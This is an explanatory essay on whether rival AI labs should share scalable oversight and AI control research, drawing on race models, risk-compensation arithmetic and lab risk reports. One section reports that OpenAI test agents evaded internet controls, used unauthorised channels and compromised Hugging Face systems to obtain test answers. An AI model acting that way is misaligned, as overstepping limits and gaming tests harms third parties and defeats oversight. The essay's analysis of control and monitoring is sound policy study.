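# Should rival AI labs share their research on scalable oversight and AI control?

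## What would be shared, and between whom

Frontier labs are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba train models not far behind. As these models take on harder work, people find it harder to judge the results. Two lines of research try to address this problem. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people, often with AI help, judge and correct AI work that is too hard or too long for them to check unaided. AI control covers safeguards meant to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm even if its aims turn out to be bad.

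The labs are also rivals. Commercial rivals compete for the same customers, and geopolitical rivals are based in competing states. A lab that shares a way to make its own systems safer could make everyone's safer, but it could also help a competitor build a stronger product or a hostile state build a stronger weapon. The outcome depends a good deal on what the lab shares, with whom and how.

### Checking work that nobody can check alone

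Labs have long trained chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training moves the model towards answers that people rate highly. This relies on judging an answer being easier than writing one, which is usually true but stops helping once tasks become hard enough. If a model writes a long program that the rater cannot follow, the rating reflects only how good the program looks, so training rewards the model for writing programs that look good, whether or not they are.

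*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy tried at OpenAI. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a short Python function that opens a file only if it is in a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with those characters. The answer reads well but is wrong, because the location of a file in "/safedir-old" begins the same way. A second model, CriticGPT, quoted the faulty line, explained the flaw and proposed a more reliable check. A person reviewing the code can then keep, edit or discard the comment.

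To train the critic, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe them, so that competing critiques could be ranked against a known fault. The critic caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who typically spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code. On mistakes that a model had made by itself, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, which is a decent argument for keeping a person involved. These models are now old, but the trade-off between catching real bugs and reporting false ones remains. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a November paper on AI systems that audit code, gives the rate of false alarms beside every figure for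 faults found.

Code is a fairly easy case for oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more general method, in which people split a task they cannot judge into parts they can, then combine their judgments of the parts to judge the whole. In another proposal, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. According to the same paper, it is unclear whether any of these methods works for open-ended research.

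There is also little on record about what labs use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab running such protocols in production. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes frontier developers as increasingly using AI to oversee AI in-house. Both can be true because labs probably do a fair amount of this without writing it up, in which case rivals cannot learn about it by reading.

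### Safeguards for a system nobody trusts

Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our priority research areas*, distinguishes alignment research from AI control. Alignment research aims to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, while AI control aims to stop those actions even when a system does attempt them. Control resembles a bank's rule that large transfers need two signatures, which works without the bank knowing which clerk is dishonest. For an AI system, the measures are broadly limits on what it can reach, monitoring of what it does, and people with the power to stop it.

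Researchers already apply control techniques to AI agents (models that plan and act over many steps with little human involvement). But *Comprehension Audits* points out that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that these techniques make a powerful and possibly ill-disposed system safe to deploy.

Most of these safeguards are outside the model, in the developer's own computer systems. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the developer's monitoring doesn't cover downloaded copies. Because the safeguards are part of the developer's systems, much of what a lab knows about control is probably specific to its own operation, and harder to describe in a paper than a training recipe is.

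### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the models, running under reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model used only internally drove most of this activity. The agents were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The evaluation group METR investigated independently and counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 that exchanged more than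 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised to keep sharing what it learned. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own tests until 20 July, so for several days Hugging Face could not know where the attack came from. Faster information sharing between companies would have helped, but it is less clear that better methods from a rival would have, since OpenAI was not using all the safeguards it already had.

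On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part, staff of the leading American labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatures at 1,224. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, so that the world could gain time to, among other things, "strengthen oversight" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories' reason for not slowing down alone was competition. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains, everyone may be safer if all the labs slow together, but a lab that slows alone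 risks losing.

In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at top speed for much longer, a remark that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. The same month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
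2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf was more sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and questioning whether the industry should police itself at all. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to principles for legislation.

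None of the three steps is a plan for exchanging research. But Amodei argues for slowing down because he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Labs would make much less progress in that time if five of them separately discovered the same flaw than if one found it and told the other four.

### What could change hands

The phrase "safety research" covers things that give away very different amounts about the lab they come from. Roughly from least to most revealing:

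- A finding that a failure exists, for instance that agents working on separate tasks may start to cooperate without permission. The recipient learns what to look for.
- A test for the failure. The recipient can run it on its own models, and also learns something about what the sender worries about.
- A software tool, such as a program that monitors agents. This saves the recipient the engineering and may show how parts of the sender's systems fit together.
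- A training method, such as the recipe for CriticGPT. Here capability spillover becomes a worry, that is, a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give RLHF as their example.
- Operational know-how: which alarms deserve attention, who may halt a training run, what went wrong last time. Much of it is in people's heads, so it travels by conversation and visits.
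- Access to a model, which can mean anything from ordinary use to a copy of the trained parameters. Even ordinary use allows distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The order has exceptions at both ends. In its public account of the July incident, OpenAI mainly reported findings, but it also revealed to competitors the existence and rough size of an unreleased model. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, so neither had to give the other much access that a paying customer didn't already have.

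### By what route

Open publication is the simplest route. It costs little and reaches academics, start-ups and every rival at once, and nobody can take it back.

Companies can share more selectively within a closed group. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The first three have used it to share information about Chinese attempts at distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Two labs can also deal with each other directly. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this allows binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise, though fear of antitrust law, which polices agreements between competitors, may deter companies.

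A trusted intermediary decides, within agreed limits, what information to pass between the parties. METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on AI control, came close to this role when they investigated the July incident and published their own report. An evaluator embedded at several labs could in principle warn one lab about a failure seen at another without describing how the other lab trains its models. Each lab would have to trust the evaluator's discretion, which would be hard for such secretive companies.

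The remaining route is through governments. A lab can brief its own government, and a Frontier Model Forum issue brief on information sharing (2026) describes voluntary, often informal briefings on new capabilities, emerging threats or early test results. Governments can also fund research and bring the parties together, as the UK government does with its Alignment Project. They can work with one another too, and the American and British AI safety institutes have run a joint testing exercise. Official talks on AI between the United States and China have been much more limited.

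### Why the kind of rival matters

OpenAI and Anthropic are commercial rivals under the same legal system. By sharing, each mostly risks losing revenue, and the corresponding vice is safety hoarding, which means keeping useful safety research private for commercial gain. A court can enforce a contract that binds the recipient, and if both companies delay, a single government can order them to share.

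Very little of that holds between an American lab and a Chinese one. Bucknall and colleagues describe why states worry about such exchanges: joint safety work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular catch up, expose information that bears on national security, or give someone a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in software that both sides build. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the political concern bluntly in September, saying that if the Chinese "were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters", according to Axios.

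An AI accident in one country can do harm in another, which still gives states a reason to share that is weaker between companies competing for customers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba and Huawei, builds on this. It uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that competitors can work on together at minimal risk, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety, and applies it to risk thresholds, incident reporting and hardware that lets one party verify another's promises. Its section on scalable oversight does not use the label, and warns that these techniques may make things worse if developers use them to build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. The document says it leaves some areas of mutual interest unmarked, so the missing label is only weak evidence that rivals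 would find it harder to agree on sharing this research.

That warning is close to a more general problem called risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety measure has made each one less dangerous. A lab that receives an excellent monitor may use it to run systems it would otherwise have left switched off. Either kind of rival could do this, but a lab can at least hope to see what a commercial rival in the same country does next, particularly if both have embedded evaluators.

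The two kinds of rivalry also overlap, since Alibaba competes with OpenAI for some of the same customers, and rivals of both kinds can read an openly published paper. So the question has to specify which result would be shared, with which rival, and through which channel. OpenAI could announce publicly that its agents had banded together. Anthropic could give Google a monitoring tool under contract. An American lab could give a Chinese lab its method for training a critic, with both governments' consent. Someone might sensibly support the first, want to see the contract before deciding on the second, and oppose the third.

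## How sharing changes the total risk

A bad enough AI accident would harm people outside the lab that caused it, and this is the basis of the main argument for sharing. Suppose two labs have chances p₁ and p₂ of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the chance that neither lab causes one, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

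Suppose the leading lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival has a 10% chance. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The total risk is 10.9%. The leader then finds a method that halves the risk at any lab that uses it. If the leader keeps the method to itself, the total falls to 10.45%. If only the rival used it, the total would fall to 5.95%, and if both did, to about 5.5%. Even if the leader made its own systems perfectly safe, it would still face a 10% chance of catastrophe from its rival.

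With more rivals, reducing their risk matters even more compared with reducing the leader's. If the same leader has four rivals, each with a 10% risk, the total is about 35%. Halving the leader's risk lowers the total to 34.7%, while halving every rival's lowers it to about 19%. The leader has to make the discovery only once, since a written method costs almost nothing to copy, though each recipient still has to pay its own engineers to install it.

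Secrecy also leads labs to duplicate each other's research. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race in which the leader can share some of its discoveries with the laggard. Both sides then learn as fast, on average, as they would by working separately, while spending less. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, because it receives technology that the leader has already tested. The model is about technology in general, but avoiding repeated mistakes is probably more valuable for safeguards than for most technologies, because repeating a mistake with safeguards could be catastrophic.

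The example assumes that the method halves the risk at both labs. Reducing the leader's risk by one percentage point is worth about as much as reducing the rival's by one, so the rival matters more only because its risk is higher and halving it removes more points. If the rival's risk is 10% because it ignores the safeguards it already has, giving it another won't lower that risk to 5%. The argument therefore needs evidence that rivals would use what they received.

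Labs that share a monitor may share its blind spots, so their accidents could coincide, but that alone does not raise the total risk. If the leader had an accident only when the rival did too, the chance of at least one accident would be 10%, slightly less than before. The main danger is that every lab adopts the same monitor and stops looking for alternatives. A flaw in that monitor would then raise the risk at every lab, and no lab would be using a different method that might expose it.

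### Public goods and the weakest link

Economists call something a public good if one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. The absence of a catastrophe is a public good. Knowledge of how to prevent one meets only the first condition, because a lab can keep it secret.

People tend to contribute too little to public goods, since each contributor pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds this into a model of three racing labs. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two thirds fall on its competitors. (The rest of humanity does not appear in the labs' calculations at all, so if anything this is generous to them.)

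Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find the same effect between states. In their basic model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster. In a variant, the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if both states ran risky tests along the way, and both states then take fewer precautions. The size of the drop depends on enmity, meaning how much a state minds the other one winning. If enmity is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and neither state knows how capable it is, making the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's lowers each state's chosen level of safety to 55% of what it was, unless it was already at the maximum. They take a real example, acid rain, from the economist Todd Sandler. Since 1985 states have cut sulphur emissions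 far more than nitrogen oxides, because a country that cuts its sulphur keeps more of the benefit at home.

Even a selfish lab could have reason to give its safety research away if safety is what the economist Jack Hirshleifer called a "weakest link" public good. On his imaginary island, each citizen builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. A citizen who already has a tall dyke gains nothing by making it taller, but gains a lot by helping a neighbour whose dyke is low.

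AI labs differ slightly from the island case because each lab's risk adds something to the total. They come close to it when one lab is much more dangerous than the rest, as in the example with 1% and 10%. If two labs each have an illustrative 5% risk, the total is 9.75%. One of them can reduce the total to about 7.4% by halving its own risk, and to about 4.9% if it also shares the method and the rival does the same. Sharing roughly doubles the reduction, so about half of it comes from the rival's use of the method, compared with nearly all of it in the earlier example.

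In the weakest-link case, it also matters which labs share. If three careful American labs exchange everything they know but the most dangerous lab is not among them, the sharing mostly improves safety at labs that were already fairly safe.

### Risk compensation

Even if the safeguards work and every rival installs them, risk compensation could still raise the total risk. In the classic example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, and that this had cancelled out most or all of the benefit. Later research on seat-belt laws has generally found a much smaller effect.

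A simple formula for a lab's risk is b·h·(1 − q), where b is the danger of one unit of risky deployment without safeguards, h is the amount of such deployment, and q is the share of the danger that safeguards remove. If a shared method raises q to q′, the lab's risk goes up only if the lab responds by increasing h by a factor of more than (1 − q)/(1 − q′).

Suppose the method raises q from 0.2 to 0.6, so that the share of the danger that gets through falls from 80% to 40%. The lab's risk would then rise only if it more than doubled its risky deployment. If it increased that deployment by 50%, its risk would still fall by 25%, compared with 50% if it kept deployment the same.

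The break-even point is much lower for small improvements. If q goes from 0.6 to 0.65, a 14% increase in deployment is enough to cancel the gain. If q goes from 0.9 to 0.99, deployment would have to grow tenfold to do the same. So risk compensation is a better argument against sharing minor improvements than major ones.

Only the growth in deployment that the safeguard causes should count. AI companies also expand deployment for other reasons, and a lab that was going to run ten times as many agents next year anyway is safer with a good monitor than without one. The formula is least reassuring for a system that a lab has kept switched off, because h is zero and so is the risk from running it. Any safeguard just good enough to persuade the lab to switch the system on will raise the risk, however much of the danger it removes.

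The formula also holds b constant, but capability spillover could raise it. A smaller increase in deployment would then cancel the benefit.

### Safety knowledge in models of a race

The formula gives the break-even point but not how a lab would respond, which depends partly on what its competitors do. Economists and political scientists have formally modeled these responses. None of the models makes very precise predictions, but they are useful for finding the assumptions under which safety knowledge increases the total risk.

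*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest and simplest of these models. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, using the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

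Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so its expected gain is s·e·ε/μ. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if it exceeds 1. Safety therefore tends to fall as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

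The model doesn't include teams sharing safety methods, but its algebra can represent one kind of sharing. Suppose pooled research halves the speed every team must give up for each unit of safety. This has the same effect as doubling μ, and a higher μ never makes the race more dangerous, whatever the teams know about each other. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set at 2 for illustration.

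| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Maximum enmity, safety costs half as much speed | 0% | 8% | 23% |

On this model, rivals should share anything that makes safety easier to achieve. But a team in the model decides only how many corners to cut. It cannot choose to build something less powerful or to wait, so the model leaves out the possibility that a safety method could make teams less willing to do either.

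*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds those options. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that waits long enough learns enough for the technology to be perfectly safe. The risk of each version depends on knowledge in the same way for both states, so an improvement in safety benefits both, as it would if one shared it with the other.

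In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state starts out ahead. When the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, there is an equilibrium in which both states hold off, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds off at first, but both states use the powerful version once they are level. Below about 17%, both use the powerful version at every stage. The chance that the race ends in disaster jumps each time the technology becomes safe enough to cross one of these thresholds, then falls as it gets safer still. Safety research that reduced the risk per deployment from 21% to 16% could therefore leave both states worse off, while research that reduced it to almost nothing would help.

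This fits the break-even formula, in which small improvements are the easiest to cancel out. Stafford and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be better to delay sharing safety research until it can cut the risk substantially. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers have held back from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade a government that the weapons were safe enough to field.

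Their result about enmity is more surprising. Bitter enemies deploy dangerous technology even when the risk is high, so they have less restraint to lose, and a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the total risk. Backfiring is more of a worry between rivals who only mildly dislike each other, because they were being careful. One might have guessed that helping an enemy was the reckless option and helping a friendly competitor the safe one. As far as risk compensation goes, the model points the other way. (There are of course other reasons not to help an enemy.)

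The sudden jumps come partly from giving each state only a few options. A real lab can deploy a system to a hundred people or a thousand, or turn off some of its functions, so its response would probably be smoother. That doesn't rule out backfiring, but the 17% and 20% thresholds are features of the example, not estimates.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance. A safety threshold, which represents something like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh study whether the firms race or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as the threshold does.

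In the simplest version, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability increases its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's capability reduces them. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these values, either pacing or all-out racing can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

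In this model, safety research can make the threshold rise faster or reduce the hazard, and these have opposite effects. With α = 2 and β = 1, the values Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations, and a threshold that rises at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is 0.4, the firms race. If pooled research makes the threshold rise at 0.85 of top speed, the cutoffs drop to 0.15 and 0.3, and racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the firms can grow almost as fast without the danger and have little reason to accept it. But if the hazard starts at 0.6 and the firms are pacing, a safeguard that halves the hazard to 0.3 without changing the threshold's original speed makes pacing unsustainable, and the firms go from no risk to a race in which the risk never goes away.

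This distinction corresponds roughly to the one between scalable oversight and AI control. Scalable oversight, if it works, is like raising the threshold, while control is more like reducing the hazard above it. Control would therefore be riskier to share, at least between rivals who are holding back. If the rivals are racing anyway, a lower hazard is a benefit. The match is inexact because researchers can also use what they learn from a good monitor to raise the threshold.

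Gan is the only one of these who tries to estimate how much of the benefit a race between AI labs would cancel. The three labs in the model divide their computing power between customers, safety research and making their models more capable. They get through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure borrowed from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan then makes everyone's safety research 25% more productive. If the labs did not react, the risk would fall to 63%. But they increase the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Their reaction cancels about 26% of the benefit, and between 26% and 34% across all the improvements Gan tries, up to a doubling of productivity.

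In this model, then, risk compensation offsets some of the safety gain but falls well short of cancelling it. The figure depends on the assumptions, which Gan describes as illustrative. For instance, when safety research becomes twice as productive, the labs hit a ceiling at 95% of their computing power and cannot race any faster. When it becomes one and a half times as productive, they stay well below that ceiling and give back only about a third of the gain.

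The same results also cover a case where safety research becomes less productive. At three quarters of the original productivity, the labs race at the maximum speed because a month's delay teaches them too little about safety to be worth the wait, and the risk rises to 89%. This counts against the idea that withholding safety research would make rivals more careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that fear restrains anyone. It models a race between two players, such as the United States and China, in which a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when each player decides whether to move first, so greater danger does not deter racing. This seems to imply that less danger would not encourage racing either, and that rivals could share safety knowledge without much risk compensation. But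 the model does not directly test the effect of one player teaching the other, because it gives both the same fixed rate of learning about safety.

These models therefore differ mainly on whether the prospect of catastrophe deters anyone. Better safeguards can lead rivals to speed up if fear is holding them back, but mostly just make them safer if they are already going as fast as they can. "Pacing the Frontier", which staff and executives signed in July 2026, described labs that were worried but carried on because of the competition, which sounds more like the second case. Labs may still be afraid to switch on particular systems.

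There is a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a race respond mainly to their position, acting less safely when they fall behind, rather than to the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with language models in this kind of game, describes the rules. In each round, a company makes either a safe move, which advances it by 1 and costs it something, or an unsafe move, which advances it by 1.5 and adds to its chance of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes the prize unless its accumulated risk results in a setback.

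If being ahead or behind affects players' choices more than risk does, making the unsafe move less dangerous should not change their behaviour much. This is some evidence against strong risk compensation. But the setback in the game hits only the winner, while an AI catastrophe would hit everyone, and people playing for a prize are not much like a company with a board and investors. The experiment also raises the worry that a rival's response to shared research could depend on whether the research leaves it feeling ahead or behind.

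### What sharing reveals about who is ahead

A lab can't easily share safety research without revealing something about its own progress. In its account of the July incident, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had an unreleased model. Whether this matters depends on how rivals respond when they learn how close the race is.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the first row of the table above, the risk rises from 0% to 33% when each team learns its own capability, and to 42% when they all learn each other's. A team that knows its rival is just behind it will cut corners to stay in front. When there is less enmity between teams, knowing only their own capability can be riskier than knowing everyone's, but the risk is always lowest when they know neither.

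Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the effect of public knowledge on risk depends on how decisive a small lead is. Armstrong's team assumed that the highest score always wins. If luck also plays a part, cutting corners on safety improves the chance of winning less, and closely matched rivals become more careful. In the simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous only when leads are very decisive. Otherwise it is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, mainly because states that learn they are far behind stop taking chances.

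The Cold War has examples of both. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built as fast as it could. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that buildup. Sputnik, on the other hand, was a true and public demonstration of Soviet progress, and it hurried the Americans, who launched their own satellite four months later.

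Fudenberg and Koh find a further benefit of openness. If firms can hide their internal models for a while before release, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, the race has a single round, so learning that a rival is close only makes a team nervous. Fudenberg and Koh model a longer race, in which each firm can respond to what it sees and hold back for as long as it sees the other doing the same.

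For safety research, this suggests sharing methods without revealing who is ahead, at least where rivals have no agreement to hold back. A lab can describe a failure and how to test for it without saying how large the model was or when it finished training, or it can let an embedded evaluator pass on the warning. Rivals that do have an agreement would want to share information about their progress, since each needs to know that the other is keeping to it.

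Gan considers a much more open arrangement, in which labs publish all their capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research speeds up every other lab's, so each has reason to consider all the danger it adds. In the model, the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly, and the period of rapid progress lasts 69 months instead of 18. This contrasts with the usual fear that safety research will leak capabilities to competitors. The result depends on complete and immediate publication, because a lab that publishes late or withholds its best work restores the incentive to race. Gan also points out that findings would reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

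### Sharing in exchange for restraint

The obvious way to keep a recipient from using a safeguard to take more risks is to ask it to limit its risky deployment. In the illustrative case where q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a recipient that agreed to expand that deployment by no more than half would end up with at least a quarter less risk than before.

Stafford and Trager study a similar bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Its model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power.

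Sharing knowledge is a more reliable way for the leader to keep a laggard out of the race than paying it money. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be too far ahead for the laggard to threaten to catch up, and the leader will then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the deal. Such deals can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

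Deals in which a leading lab gives a rival something in return for restraint do not always work. When the rewards for winning are high, they work only if the gap between the two labs is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far enough ahead has no need to offer a deal, and a rival that is close enough would rather try to win.

The discoveries in this model are useful in their own right, and it is less clear that rivals would accept safety methods in exchange for restraint. A lab that doesn't worry much about catastrophe will not give up much for a better way to prevent one. It would give up more for a method that also improved its products, as RLHF did, but then the leader would be sharing capabilities as well as safety research, and must decide whether the restraint it gets is worth that. A deal over pure safety research seems most likely between labs that both already worry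 about catastrophe.

### When only careful labs adopt

Some people who work on AI safety argue that safety research can also increase risk without making anyone more reckless. Without regulation, a lab can choose whether to adopt a new safeguard. Careful labs adopt it and lose some time to extra tests and failed checks, while reckless labs ignore it and don't slow down. More capable labs attract more investment and have better models to help with their research, so a small lead grows. Eventually a reckless lab takes the lead, partly because of safety research. They conclude that money and talent should go to policy work first.

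The argument is weak where it assumes that safety slows a lab down. Some safeguards do, such as long reviews before release, but others save time, such as an automatic critic that catches bugs, which most engineers would want anyway. The argument is strongest for methods that use a lot of computing power or staff time and give the user nothing in return. Sharing these methods may not help much, because most of the resources go into running them.

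Reckless labs also may not speed up when a competitor slows down. When one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, because they have one fewer serious competitor for the prize. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction from a rule holding all three labs to the careful lab's pace, so there is still a case for regulation, even though one lab's restraint helps on its own. Gan adds that if the prize were smaller, the rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

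Another version of the argument is about reputation. A respected safety team makes a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and fend off stricter rules. Critics conclude that safety researchers should stay away from such labs. The usual reply is that the labs would go on without them, with nobody inside to notice problems, argue with colleagues, or blow the whistle. Sharing research reduces the worry about reputation, because a method that every lab has does little to set apart the lab that invented it. But sharing could still give the whole industry an argument against regulation.

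## Whether the methods work and whether rivals adopt them

For sharing to reduce the total risk, a method has to work, carry over to the recipient's models, and end up in use. If each of these had an even chance and the three were independent, only one shared method in eight would do any good. (They are probably not independent, since a lab is more likely to install something that works.)

### How much the safeguards are doing

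Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the report deals with misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developer did not intend. It argues, roughly, that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely. If a model were severely misaligned across the board, the safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report rates the overall risk "low", and a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this is up from "very low" in the previous report.

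Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from the models it had in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version.

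The reason for the rating matters more to the question of sharing than the rating itself. METR gave the least credit to Anthropic's monitoring and training methods, which are the parts Anthropic can share with a rival. Anthropic can't share the limits on its own models' abilities, and those limits are disappearing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

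The October review has its own weaknesses. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, described their review as "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto it, though the company removed nothing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company to check it, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties would tend to make METR lenient, so they give more reason to doubt METR when it agrees with Anthropic than when it criticizes the company.

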